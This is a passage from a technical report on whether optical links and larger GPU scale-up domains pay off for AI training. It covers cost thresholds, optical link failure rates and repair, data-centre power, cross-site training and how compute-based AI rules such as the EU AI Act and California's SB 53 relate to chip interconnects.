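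A more expensive system can still train a model for less money if it finishes sooner. The cost of a training run is the system's cost per hour multiplied by the hours it takes. If the larger domain raises the hourly cost by a fraction c, the run costs less only when:

speedup > 1 + c

Equivalently, the larger domain must cut the time of each training step by at least c ÷ (1 + c).

| Rise in system cost | Speedup needed | Time to save in each step |
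|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 15% | 1.15 | 13% |
| 30% | 1.3 | 23% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 70% | 1.7 | 41% |

For running trained models, going from eight GPUs to 72 cost about 13% more per GPU-hour. In the measurements described earlier, this extra cost paid for itself several times over at some response speeds, but not at all with very large batches.

For training in domains of several hundred GPUs, whether optical links are worth their cost depends on the speedup estimate. Lightmatter calculated that domain size alone made training up to 2.1 times as fast, which would justify even the 70% rise. But Nvidia's engineers now train DeepSeek-V3 with expert groups of 32 GPUs, and a run like that would probably not justify a 10% rise.

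Few companies would use such a system for only one kind of work. If optics raise the cost by 30% and double the speed of some jobs while leaving the rest unchanged, those jobs must make up at least 46% of the original workload to justify the extra cost. If those jobs run only 1.4 times as fast, they must make up at least 81%.

Nvidia could lower the threshold by installing half as many links between racks, so that the optics add about 15% to the cost instead of 30%. Exchanges between racks would take longer but would still be much faster than over the scale-out network. This may be better value for many buyers, since today's models rarely need the full bandwidth between racks.

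A company could instead spend the same money on 30% more GPUs in ordinary racks. This could also make training up to 1.3 times as fast if the additional GPUs work as efficiently as the first ones, but that efficiency is harder to maintain in very large runs. A company may also be unable to buy more chips, or have no more power at its site. If power is the limit, CPO has to speed up training by only 8% to 12% to make up for the electricity it uses, so a company short of power could reasonably buy optics that would be a poor investment for others.

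## Would lasers and fibres fail too often?

At the best failure rates published so far, one of the optical links in an NVL576 would fail every few days, more often than one of its GPUs would. That is tolerable if training can continue without the link, as it already does on some scale-out networks. If every fault stopped the job, a large training run would lose much of its time to restarts.

### How optical links fail

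Patel and colleagues say the laser is often the first part of an optical link to fail. Its output fades with age, and heat speeds up the ageing. A fast switch chip gives off hundreds of watts of heat, which makes the switch package a poor place for a laser, according to Idnani (2026) in *Reliability Becomes the New Currency*, an article from the laser maker Lumentum.

Dirt is a more ordinary problem. The light-carrying core of a typical fibre is about nine thousandths of a millimetre wide, so a speck of dust in a connector can block it. Technicians spend a lot of time cleaning fibre ends. Bernadskiy and colleagues write that replacing a part can itself cause a fault by contaminating the fibre connections. Fibre can also crack, or leak light if bent too sharply. At 200 Gb/s per fibre, a full-bandwidth NVL576 would need about 83,000 fibres between its leaf and spine switches. The trade site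 Converge Digest reports that Broadcom considers manual fibre routing a major bottleneck.

In many faults, the link drops out and comes back a moment later, which engineers call a "flap". *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) puts the average time between permanent failures of a transceiver at millions of hours, but the time between flaps at only hundreds of thousands. It gives an industry projection that a cluster with ten million transceivers would see a flap about every 48 seconds, which works out to one per transceiver every 15 years.

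Better optics would not end flapping, because some flaps start in the network cards. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) reports that cards regularly hit an error and reset their own links.

### Counting failures

Engineers measure reliability in FIT, the number of failures per billion device-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so 10,000 lasers at 100 FIT each would give:

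10,000 × 8,760 × 100 ÷ 10⁹ = 8.8 failures a year

Dividing a billion by the FIT rate gives the mean time between failures (MTBF) in hours. Published rates differ enormously, partly because they describe different things.

| Device | FIT | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One VCSEL | 0.03–0.07 | Tests at 85–120°C | Kohli and Teissier |
| One microLED | 0.1 | Expected rate | Kohli and Teissier |
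| One Lumentum pump laser | under 1 | 20 billion hours in telecom networks | Idnani |
| 3.2 Tb/s engine with 32 VCSELs | 6.4 | Estimate | Kohli and Teissier |
| 3.2 Tb/s engine with 1,600 microLEDs | 160 | Estimate, LEDs only | Kohli and Teissier |
| CPO switch port | about 385 | Meta's laboratory test | Patel and colleagues |
| Pluggable transceiver | 1,000–2,000 | Meta | Patel and colleagues |

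A CPO port fails thousands of times as often as a single VCSEL, partly because it also has drivers, receivers, connectors and firmware. A laser maker's FIT rate is therefore a poor guide to how often links will drop.

Lumentum based its laser for CPO on the pump lasers in the table. It ran the new lasers for more than 100 million device-hours under extra stress, and none failed. By the usual statistical rule, their failure rate under those conditions is therefore unlikely to be above 30 FIT. The test does not show that the new laser matches the rate of under 1 FIT that the pump lasers achieved in the field.

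### Meta's test

The best public data on CPO comes from Meta, which ran 15 Broadcom switches in a laboratory for about 11 months. The test totalled 15 million hours because, as Patel and colleagues explain, each 400 Gb/s port was counted separately. The ports had no uncorrectable errors in the first four million of those hours. Over the whole test they averaged 2.6 million hours between failures, compared with 0.5 to 1 million for pluggable transceivers.

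An average of 2.6 million hours implies only about six failures. With so few, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 6.8 million hours. CPO still looks better than pluggables, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

Operators worry most about failures that a technician cannot repair on site. Kohli and Teissier put the rate of these below 66 FIT, and Patel and colleagues give the same rate as 0.06% per year. Both figures are equivalent to one failure in 15 million hours, the length of the test. According to Converge Digest's *PECC Summit* (2025), Drew Alduino, Meta's director of optical infrastructure, said in October 2025 that the test had produced no such failures. So 66 FIT is presumably an upper limit that Meta or Broadcom derived from seeing none. At the usual 95% confidence, the upper limit would be 200 FIT.

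Patel and colleagues want much larger trials before operators commit billions of dollars. Temperatures may vary more in a working data centre, dust could get inside the switch, and the next CPO switches will use a different kind of optical link. Broadcom describes Meta's laboratory as a high-temperature environment, so the test was harsh in one respect. By March 2026 Meta had run a second phase of CPO systems for more than 50 million device-hours. Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026) reports that the early results were again better than those for pluggables, but Alduino said Meta needed more time to settle on an MTBF.

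All these tests compare CPO with pluggable optics, but scale-up domains now use copper. Alduino treats copper as the standard to beat and asks how anything could be more reliable than a wire.

### What one failure does to a large domain

When one GPU drops out of a tensor or expert group, the others lack its part of the layer, so the group stops, and so does the copy of the model that it belongs to. Arfeen and colleagues calculate that with just 0.1% of GPUs out of action, a cluster that uses tensor groups of 64 has only 94% of its GPUs available. The chance that all n GPUs in a group are working is 0.999ⁿ, which gives:

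| GPUs that stop together | Share of groups with a failed GPU |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% |
| 64 | 6% |
| 576 | 44% |
| 1,152 | 68% |

Arfeen and colleagues simulated 15 days of failures at the rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 training run, with hardware repairs taking three to five days. More than 0.1% of the GPUs were out 81% of the time. At three times that failure rate, availability for groups of 64 GPUs fell to 80% at its lowest point. Meta's cluster used eight-GPU servers, and they expect higher failure rates in 72-GPU racks, which have more parts.

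The last two rows of the table apply only if one group fills the whole domain. A 576-GPU domain split into nine groups of 64 would lose about 6% of its groups, the same share as in separate racks.

A larger domain also makes better use of spare GPUs. Suppose eight racks each keep one spare for their own use. With 0.1% of GPUs out, there is about a 2% chance that some rack has two failures and runs short. If the eight racks form one domain with full bandwidth between them, any spare can replace any GPU, and two shared spares give the same 2% chance of running short. Google gets a similar benefit by swapping whole 64-chip blocks.

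### Training with part of a group missing

Arfeen and colleagues propose software that keeps a damaged group of GPUs running. If two GPUs in a group of 32 fail, the software divides the group's matrices among the other 30. Because each remaining GPU then has more work, the software gives the group's copy of the model fewer text sequences, seven instead of eight in the paper's example, so that the group still finishes each step on time.

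The copies must still combine their gradients, but they now divide them differently. Each healthy group rearranges its gradients to match the 30-way split before the exchange and moves the results back afterwards. The GPUs do most of this rearranging during the backward pass. In a prototype on 16 A100s, it slowed a training step by less than 1%.

The researchers also propose racks that can give the surviving GPUs up to 30% more power. With 15% more power, 30 GPUs can process all eight sequences as fast as 32 normally would. They simulated all three options on 32,000 GPUs with 32-GPU domains. Each copy of the model filled eight domains, so dropping a copy because one GPU failed left 255 working GPUs idle.

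| Response to a failed GPU | Largest loss of throughput | Spare domains to keep the full batch |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the whole copy | 12% | 90 |
| Run the group with fewer GPUs | 3% | 16 |
| Run it with fewer GPUs and more power | under 1% | 0 |

Ninety spare domains are 2,880 GPUs, or about 9% of the cluster. The power option uses stronger power supplies and cooling in every rack instead of spare domains. In all three cases the job still has to restart after each failure, so these remedies keep capacity from sitting idle during repairs but don't prevent the time lost when the job stops.

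The method would work less well for experts. If one GPU fails in a group of 64 that holds 256 experts, four of the remaining 63 must hold five experts instead of four. Those four do about 25% more expert work, and the rest of the group waits for them unless the software also rebalances the load.

### When a link fails but the GPUs still work

A full-bandwidth NVL576 would have 41,472 optical ports of 400 Gb/s, counting both ends of each link. At Meta's failure rate for CPO, one of these ports would fail every 63 hours. With pluggables, one would fail every 13 hours, based on Meta's worldwide average of 550,000 hours between failures. Kohli and Teissier describe the tested unit as an 800 Gb/s tile, and if they are right, failures would be half as frequent. For comparison, if 0.1% of the GPUs are out at any time and each repair takes three to five days, a GPU in the domain fails every five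 to nine days.

A job on 32,832 GPUs would use 57 such domains. With CPO, a port somewhere in the job would fail about every 66 minutes. If restarting and repeating lost work took 15 minutes after each failure, the job would lose nearly a quarter of its time. With pluggables, a port would fail about every 14 minutes, and training would hardly advance.

Most link faults on recent scale-out networks no longer stop a job, although Kohli and Teissier assume that every error forces a restart and estimate that more reliable optics could halve the cost of training. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters. Each network card divides its connection into four or eight slower ports, which lead to separate sets of switches, and sends successive packets over more than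 a hundred paths. If a packet disappears, the card stops using that path within tens of microseconds and resends the packet by another.

Links between switches now flap constantly during OpenAI's training runs with almost no effect, and repairing them has become a low priority. Faults nearer the GPU do more harm. In one job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty transceiver on a switch repeatedly cut the switch's links to three of the job's servers. Throughput fell by about 25% for a minute and then recovered fully. The transceiver on the network card remains a single point of failure. If it flaps, all the card's ports drop together and its connections break, though Araujo and colleagues say this is rare.

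The layout of an NVL576 would allow something similar. In the full-bandwidth design worked out earlier, each GPU's 72 lanes lead to 72 different leaf switches, so if one switch chip failed, each GPU in that rack would lose only 1.4% of its bandwidth. Software would have to move the traffic to the other lanes quickly. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) reports that in simulations of a 256,000-GPU scale-out network, collectives took 53% longer when the network needed 100 milliseconds to respond to a failed link, and 260% longer when it needed 300 milliseconds.

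Recovery is harder for NVLink than for OpenAI's network. OpenAI's network carries only writes, which the network card can resend while the GPU does other work. NVLink also carries direct reads from other GPUs' memory, and a program that needs the data can't continue until it arrives.

### Lambda's 10,000 GPUs

In November 2026 the cloud company Lambda announced the first large deployment of CPO, a network that connects more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at its campus in Quebec. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the network runs production AI work. In Lambda's benchmarks, the optics ran at a median of 36°C, compared with 51°C for pluggables, and latency was 4% to 10% lower.

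Nvidia, which makes the switches, says they are up to 15 times as reliable as conventional optics. Lambda's announcement repeats the figure without failure counts. EconoTimes' *Lambda cuts network delays in AI cluster tests, Nvidia says* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not say when the tests took place or how long they lasted.

Lambda's network is scale-out, and the company's *Silicon Photonics for AI Clusters* uses that term. The CPO switches carry InfiniBand traffic between GB300 NVL72 racks, while the GPUs inside each rack still communicate over copper NVLink. The deployment has not made any scale-up domain larger than 72 GPUs.

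It does put about as much CPO into daily use as a large scale-up domain would need. Lambda's *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us* gives a planning figure of 216 switches for a cluster of 10,368 GPUs. Their combined optical bandwidth is about 24,900 Tb/s, 1.5 times that of a full-bandwidth NVL576. Counted as 400 Gb/s ports, they would pass Meta's total of 15 million port-hours in ten days. If Lambda published its failure counts after a few months, operators would know how often CPO fails in ordinary service. They would still not know how NVLink handles a failed link, or how long optics last when they share a package with a GPU.

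### Replacing the parts

A technician can swap a pluggable module in seconds. A fault in a CPO switch may mean taking the whole switch out of the rack, as ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly* notes. Removing one of the Broadcom switches that Meta tested would disconnect 64 ports of 800 Gb/s. Alduino has warned that operators would have to buy extra capacity to cover such repairs.

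In NVL576 the optics would be in the switches, so a failed optical engine would at worst ruin a switch package. An NVL1152 with optical links throughout would also have optics in the GPU packages. Yi and Wilkerson warn that one faulty optical interface can compromise the entire package, including a processor worth many times as much as the optics.

Meta's results suggest a limit to this risk. Each GPU would have the equivalent of 36 ports of 400 Gb/s. If each port failed at the ceiling rate of 66 FIT, about 2% of GPU packages a year would have an optical fault that nobody could repair on site. At the stricter ceiling of 200 FIT, the figure would be 6%. The repair times in Arfeen and colleagues' simulation imply that 7% to 12% of GPUs already fail each year for other reasons. If optics beside a hot GPU last as long as they did in Meta's switches, optical faults would add noticeably to an operator's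 repairs but would not account for most of them.

External lasers move the most common cause of failure out of the package. In Lambda's switches, a technician can replace the 18 laser modules from the front, but the rest of the optical path is sealed inside. Each module supplies eight ports, so a failed module would remove 6.4 Tb/s of bandwidth until someone replaced it. An NVL576 would need 2,592 modules of this size, and at 100 FIT each, about two would fail each year. Lightmatter (2026) has shown external laser modules in an accelerator tray as well as a switch tray. The modules take up space in the tray, and their connectors are another place for dust to get in.

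Links with many slow channels can include spare channels instead. Kohli and Teissier estimate that a link with 512 VCSEL channels would have a rate of about 100 FIT, and that adding 10% more channels, which requires 10% more emitters and fibre cores, would cut it to about 10. Microsoft has demonstrated a similar scheme with microLEDs, in which error correction fixes the errors from a failed channel until a spare takes over. If channels failed independently, even one spare would lower the rate far below 10 FIT, so the estimate is either very cautious or allows for faults that disable many channels at once. Spare channels can't help if the whole chip fails or the fibre bundle comes loose.

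Silicon photonics gains less from this approach because its designs often put several microring modulators on one light path. Kohli and Teissier point out that one bad ring can then disturb its neighbours.

Some manufacturers want to keep optics replaceable. CableLabs (2026) describes XPO, a planned liquid-cooled pluggable module that would carry 12.8 Tb/s and that a technician could swap. But one module would carry almost all of a GPU's 14.4 Tb/s, so a failure would nearly cut off the GPU until the module was replaced.

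## Would larger domains change clusters and the compute needed at one site?

Optical domains would change how companies buy, power and repair a cluster, because eight racks would work as one machine, but they would barely change how much computing a training run needs at one site. An eight-rack domain would use about 2 megawatts, while the largest AI campus can now supply about 1,000 megawatts to its computers.

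### Eight racks as one purchase

Manufacturers already sell racks in groups of eight. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a set of eight racks with 576 Rubin GPUs and software for managing them together. But each rack is a separate domain, so a customer could start work on five racks while waiting for the other three. If some of an NVL576's racks arrived late, the domain would be short of GPUs and some of its expensive spine switches would sit idle.

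At the earlier estimate of $67,000 per GPU, which includes the network and other cluster equipment, an NVL72 costs about $5 million. An NVL576 would cost about $39 million at the same rate, or $50 million if optics add 30%. Nvidia also plans to sell Rubin Ultra in 72- and 144-GPU domains, so only buyers who need a domain larger than one rack would have to spend that much at once. Cloud companies could also rent out parts of a large domain, as Google does with its slices.

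The group may need more than eight cabinets. A Vera Rubin rack has 36 switch chips, four in each of nine trays. By the earlier calculation, a full-bandwidth NVL576 with 144-port switches would need 72 leaf chips in each rack and 288 spine chips in total. At four per tray, the leaf chips would fill 18 trays per rack, as many as the GPUs do, and the spine chips would fill another 72 across the group. The spine switches would probably need their own cabinets unless Nvidia fit more chips in each tray or installed fewer links between racks. Patel and colleagues count six chips in each switch blade of the Kyber prototype.

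### Power, floor space and fibre

The choice of rack affects the building's design, though optical links would not in themselves make racks denser. Nvidia rates a Vera Rubin rack at 227 kilowatts at its highest power setting and advises operators to size each rack's wiring and cooling for that maximum. The Kyber rack that Nvidia announced in 2025 would draw about 600 kilowatts. In DCD's *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*, Jensen Huang explains that he announced it early because companies have to plan land and power two to three years ahead. If Kyber has been delayed to 2028, as Tom's Hardware reported, operators now designing buildings for that year must choose a power level before they know which racks they will be able to buy.

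Sites would also expand in larger steps. Nvidia has software that moves unused power between racks, so an operator can reserve less for each. In inference tests, Nvidia cut the power reserved for each Vera Rubin rack from 136 to 101 kilowatts. A site with 13.6 megawatts for its racks could then hold 134 instead of 100. The 34 additional racks would make four groups of eight, with two left over. Training leaves less unused power because its GPUs run closer to their limits.

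The racks in a group do not have to be side by side, but they must all connect to the same spine switches. At full bandwidth and 200 Gb/s per fibre, about 10,400 fibres would leave each rack of an NVL576, nine times as many as the rack's scale-out connections would need at the same speed. An operator who plans to add groups later would have to leave room for these fibres from the start.

Sharing power between racks would be harder too. If the software lowered one rack's power, that rack's GPUs would slow down, and any GPUs in the other seven racks that shared a collective with them would have to wait. The software would therefore have to treat the eight racks as one unit during training.

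Larger domains would not make the swings in a campus's power demand much worse. GPUs in a training job calculate together and then wait for data together, so their power use already rises and falls in step across the whole job, whatever the size of its domains. *Multicluster training*, a technical reference page, notes that one synchronous job can occupy most of a data centre, or several on the same electrical grid. Vera Rubin racks smooth these swings with capacitors that store 400 joules per GPU, enough to run the whole rack at full power for about an eighth of a second.

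### Scheduling and repair

A cluster of about 33,000 GPUs can have 460 domains of 72 GPUs or 58 of 576. The larger domains would make expert groups easier to place and spare GPUs easier to share, as described earlier. But maintenance on equipment shared by a larger domain's eight racks would affect more GPUs at once. Cloud companies have already objected to the operational burden of a two-rack design.

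Nvidia has made some repairs easier by letting administrators replace one of a Vera Rubin rack's nine switch trays while the rack keeps running. Each GPU loses a ninth of its NVLink bandwidth until the tray is replaced. If NVL576 racks work the same way, replacing a leaf tray would slow any group with GPUs in that rack but would not stop the domain. Being able to replace trays this way would matter more with optics, because an optical fault could require removing a whole tray.

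### A simpler scale-out network

Larger domains could remove a layer of switches from the scale-out network. Many clusters use a "rail" layout, in which the first GPU of every domain connects to one switch, the second GPU of every domain to another, and so on. To reach a GPU on a different rail, a message crosses the sender's domain over NVLink to a GPU on the destination's rail, then goes through that rail's switch.

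If each switch has R ports and each domain has V GPUs, one layer of switches can join R × V GPUs, as Feng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *RailX*, explain. A 51.2 Tb/s switch has 64 ports of 800 Gb/s, which gives:

| GPUs per domain | GPUs that one layer of scale-out switches can join |
|---|---|
| 8 | 512 |
| 72 | 4,608 |
| 576 | 36,864 |
| 1,152 | 73,728 |

A cluster of 33,000 GPUs would therefore need two layers with today's domains but only one with NVL576. Feng and colleagues estimate that the switch costs $40,000 and an optical link with its transceivers costs $2,000. At those prices, connecting a GPU with two 800 Gb/s ports costs about $11,800 through two layers and $5,300 through one. The $6,500 saved per GPU would cover about a third of what a buyer might pay for co-packaged optics between the racks of an NVL576.

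The saving depends on how the cluster is used. With only one layer, messages between rails would always use NVLink bandwidth, and each rail would have fewer routes around a fault. A company that rents small parts of its cluster to many customers might keep the second layer.

Feng and colleagues propose a cluster with no sharp boundary between the fast and slow networks. In their design, short electrical links join the chips in each node, and a single layer of optical circuit switches joins more than 100,000 chips. They estimate that connecting 200,000 chips at 1.8 terabytes per second each would cost $1.3 billion, or $6,500 per chip. Operators could reshape the network for each job and route around failed nodes. As in Google's pods, some messages have to pass through other nodes, so the design's saving over a conventional switched network is much smaller for all-to-all traffic than for all-reduce.

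### Two megawatts on a gigawatt campus

A domain is a tiny part of a modern AI site. The table compares the power of individual domains with the power available to computers at each large campus, excluding cooling. The campus figures are estimates from the research group Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| | Power |
|---|---|
| One Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 0.23 MW |
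| Eight such racks with CPO between them | about 2 MW |
| Eight Kyber racks at 600 kW, with CPO between them | about 5 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, November 2026 | 824 MW |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 946 MW |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, November 2026 | 1,037 MW |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin, planned for 2028 | 2,263 MW |

The eight-rack domain would use about 0.2% of New Carlisle's capacity. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the campus would have room for hundreds of such domains even if the estimate were far off. The Kyber row uses the 2025 power figure for Rubin Ultra, but the Feynman GPUs in NVL1152 may need more. Even at twice that power, the domain would use less than 1% of the campus's capacity.

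### What sets the number of chips

The number of GPUs in a training run depends on how much calculation the run needs, how fast each GPU works and how soon the company wants the model:

GPUs = total operations ÷ (operations per second per GPU × seconds)

Nvidia's data sheet for Vera Rubin uses the example of a 10-trillion-parameter MoE model that trains on 100 trillion tokens in one month. Suppose the model uses 500 billion of its parameters for each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total is:

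6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10²⁶ operations

A Rubin GPU performs up to 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers. If each GPU sustains 40% of that rate, the run needs about 16,500 GPUs for 30 days.

| | GPUs | Power of their racks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16,500 | 52 MW |
| 15 days | 33,000 | 104 MW |
| 30 days, twice as many active parameters | 33,000 | 104 MW |
| 30 days, training 1.3 times as fast thanks to larger domains | 12,700 | 40 MW |

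Domain size affects the calculation only through the speed each GPU sustains. Even the large gain assumed in the last row changes the number of GPUs less than halving the deadline does.

Nvidia's projections fit this pattern. It expects Vera Rubin NVL72 to train the 10-trillion-parameter model with a quarter as many GPUs as GB200 NVL72. In a different test, with DeepSeek-R1, it also projects a fourfold reduction for its eight-GPU Rubin servers compared with the B200 version. In both cases the chip became faster while the domain stayed the same size, at 72 GPUs in the first and eight in the second.

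The largest campuses have far more power than any of these examples needs. Companies use these campuses for inference, experiments and several training runs at once, so a campus's largest run is smaller than its total capacity.

### Holding a 10-trillion-parameter model

Domain size matters more for memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model needs 160 terabytes of memory, and each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes. The last column below is based on Xu and colleagues' assumption that 80% of the memory is usable.

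| Domain | Total memory | Largest model that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 72 Rubin GPUs | 21 TB | 1.0 trillion parameters |
| 576 Rubin GPUs | 166 TB | 8.3 trillion |
| 1,152 Rubin GPUs | 332 TB | 16.6 trillion |
| 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs, 1 TB each | 576 TB | 29 trillion |

The model needs nearly eight times the memory of one of today's racks, but it would fit easily in 1,152 GPUs. It would fit in 576 Rubin GPUs only if almost nothing else needed memory. Tithi and colleagues count 20 bytes per parameter, which would raise the requirement to 200 terabytes, more than the 576 GPUs hold.

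Nvidia plans to build the NVL576 from Rubin Ultra GPUs, which have more memory. The four-die version it announced in 2025 had one terabyte per GPU. If the two-die version has half as much, an NVL576 would have 288 terabytes, still enough for a full copy.

Once a domain holds a full copy of the model, the data crossing its boundary is mainly gradients, which the scale-out network can usually carry while the GPUs compute. This model's gradients take up 20 terabytes at two bytes each. With the gradients spread over 1,152 GPUs, each GPU would send about 35 gigabytes in an all-reduce, which takes 0.17 seconds at 200 gigabytes per second.

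But a copy can be split across several domains. Ten NVL72 racks have enough usable memory for the same model, and engineers can connect them as pipeline stages over the scale-out network. Together, the racks would draw 2.3 megawatts. So almost any site considered for frontier training can already hold many full copies, even with 72-GPU domains.

### How companies train across several sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, uses "distributed" to mean training across distant sites under one central coordinator. In the usual method, each site holds at least one complete copy of the model, adds up its own gradients, and then exchanges a single set with the other sites.

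Nvidia used this approach in a test that trained Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model, across data centres. Each site kept its own full set of optimizer records, divided among its GPUs, so no GPU had to fetch them from another site. The software also split the data exchanged between sites into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were calculating.

The leading laboratories have done this too. Google did so with its first Gemini model, although Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* says Google was using high-bandwidth fibre to connect three sites in Iowa and Nebraska, about 15 miles apart, and another about 50 miles away. *Multicluster training* also gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. In Transformer's article, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis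 says Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres.

Nvidia now sells separate network equipment for training across data centres. Nvidia's *What are people using to train across multiple data centers* recommends Spectrum-XGS between sites, in addition to the networks inside each cluster. The company says Spectrum-XGS makes communication between data centres 1.9 times as fast.

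### How much bandwidth distant sites need

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) calculates the bandwidth that two data centres need to keep their chips computing 95% of the time. With DiLoCo, each copy of the model trains separately for many steps before sharing its accumulated changes, instead of exchanging gradients at every step. The decoupled version also lets copies continue without waiting for one another.

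The paper's figures are for a model with 5 billion parameters. The last two columns show these figures multiplied by 2,000 for a 10-trillion-parameter model, assuming traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

| Method | 5 billion, 1-second steps | 5 billion, 5-second steps | 10 trillion, 1-second steps | 10 trillion, 5-second steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 198 Gb/s | 40 Gb/s | 396 Tb/s | 80 Tb/s |
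| Decoupled DiLoCo | 3.3 Gb/s | 0.68 Gb/s | 6.6 Tb/s | 1.4 Tb/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit exchange | 0.84 Gb/s | 0.17 Gb/s | 1.7 Tb/s | 0.34 Tb/s |

DiLoCo cuts the required bandwidth to about a sixtieth. Google DeepMind used the decoupled version to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, according to 4o4-ai's *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary of the company's post. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can affect how well it learns. Results with 12 billion parameters do not establish that the method works as well with trillions.

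Companies with enough fibre may not need DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites beside existing gas power plants, linked by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, and concludes that it is technically feasible with data parallelism. *Decentralized AI training*, from the news site Aigazine, gives the network's bandwidth as 6 petabits per second. A full-bandwidth NVL576 would carry 8.3 petabits per second between its eight racks, so a single 2-megawatt domain would need more bandwidth than the network linking all 10 gigawatts.

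For the same reason, optical links would not in practice let one domain span distant sites. Light can cover the distance, but the fibre connection would need thousands of times as much bandwidth per GPU as data parallelism needs. Light also takes about 0.4 milliseconds to travel 50 miles through fibre, which would nearly double the time of the 64-GPU expert exchange described earlier.

### Would larger domains make it easier to use several sites?

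Larger domains would help very little with training across sites, because the traffic between sites depends on the model's size, how often the sites exchange updates and how many bits they use for each number. A site with ten small domains sends the same gradients as a site with one large domain.

Larger domains could even raise the bandwidth needed between sites if they shorten each training step, because the sites would have less time to exchange the same gradients. In the table above, cutting the step from five seconds to one raises the required bandwidth about fivefold. A domain that made training 1.3 times as fast would require about 1.3 times the bandwidth between sites, unless the company used fewer GPUs or exchanged updates less often.

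Google has spread training over several data centres even though its domains have thousands of chips. OpenAI has done the same with Nvidia's much smaller domains. Both companies wanted more computing power than one site could provide, and a larger domain does not change that.

At the other extreme, volunteers and small companies train models over the internet on scattered machines. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that such training is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that these projects are unlikely to gather enough computing power for a frontier run this decade. They mainly lack chips, so larger domains in commercial data centres would not help them.

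### Would they favour larger models and bigger campuses?

A better argument that larger domains would favour training at one site is that engineers could use the extra memory and bandwidth to build models with more experts. Doubling the number of experts without changing how many each token uses roughly doubles the gradient data but barely changes the amount of calculation. In the one-second example, a 20-trillion-parameter model would need nearly 800 Tb/s between two sites with ordinary data parallelism, and its GPUs would have no more calculation to overlap with the transfer. A company might then prefer to keep the run on one campus, where bandwidth is cheaper. Alternatively, it could use DiLoCo, which would need only about 13 Tb/s between the sites.

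Campuses have grown quickly without larger domains. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s to 760,000 by May 2026. Nvidia's largest domain stayed at 72 GPUs over that period. The record for power doubled more slowly, every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so computing capacity per watt improved by roughly 40% a year. Companies were adding power and using more efficient chips, and they could keep doing both whether or not domains expand.

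The evidence is weakest for the largest models. The cross-site training tests described above used models of 5, 12 and 340 billion parameters, while the largest open models now have trillions. A direct test would train one very large MoE model across the same two sites, first with 72-GPU domains and then with 576-GPU domains. Nvidia does not yet sell the 576-GPU system.

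## Which rules and verification proposals depend on how chips are connected?

Most current AI rules do not depend on how chips are connected, so larger domains would barely affect them. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of fast chips that also had high bandwidth to other chips, but it dropped the bandwidth test a year later. Larger domains would cause the most trouble for a proposal to build chips that communicate at full speed only within a small, fixed group, because an ordinary commercial domain may soon have enough computing power to train a large model by itself.

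| Measure | What it counts | Status in December 2026 | Effect of larger domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operations used in training | In force | None |
| California's SB 53 | Operations used in training | In force | None |
| US chip export limits of 2022 | Chip speed and bandwidth to other chips | Replaced in 2023 | |
| US chip export limits since 2023 | Chip speed, and speed per area of silicon | In force, with later changes | Indirect |
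| US remote-access rule | Total speed of the chips serving certain customers | In force since November | Almost none |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Total speed of connected machines at one site | Revoked in 2025 | |
| Fixed-group chips | Chips that can communicate at full speed | Proposal | Large |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | Total speed of chips that share a place or network | Proposal | Almost none |

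### Rules that count training operations

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

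A single large domain could reach these thresholds. Suppose 1,152 GPUs each have a peak speed of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about what a GB200 can do with 8-bit numbers, and sustain 40% of it:

1,152 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

At that rate, the GPUs need about 50 days for 10²⁵ operations and about 500 days for 10²⁶. The assumed 40% utilization is somewhat optimistic. In Nvidia's fastest published run of DeepSeek-V3, each GB300 sustained about a third of this peak, which would lengthen the 50 days to 61. With 1,152 of the newer Rubin GPUs, at their 8-bit speed and 40% utilization, 10²⁵ operations would take 14 days and 10²⁶ would take 144.

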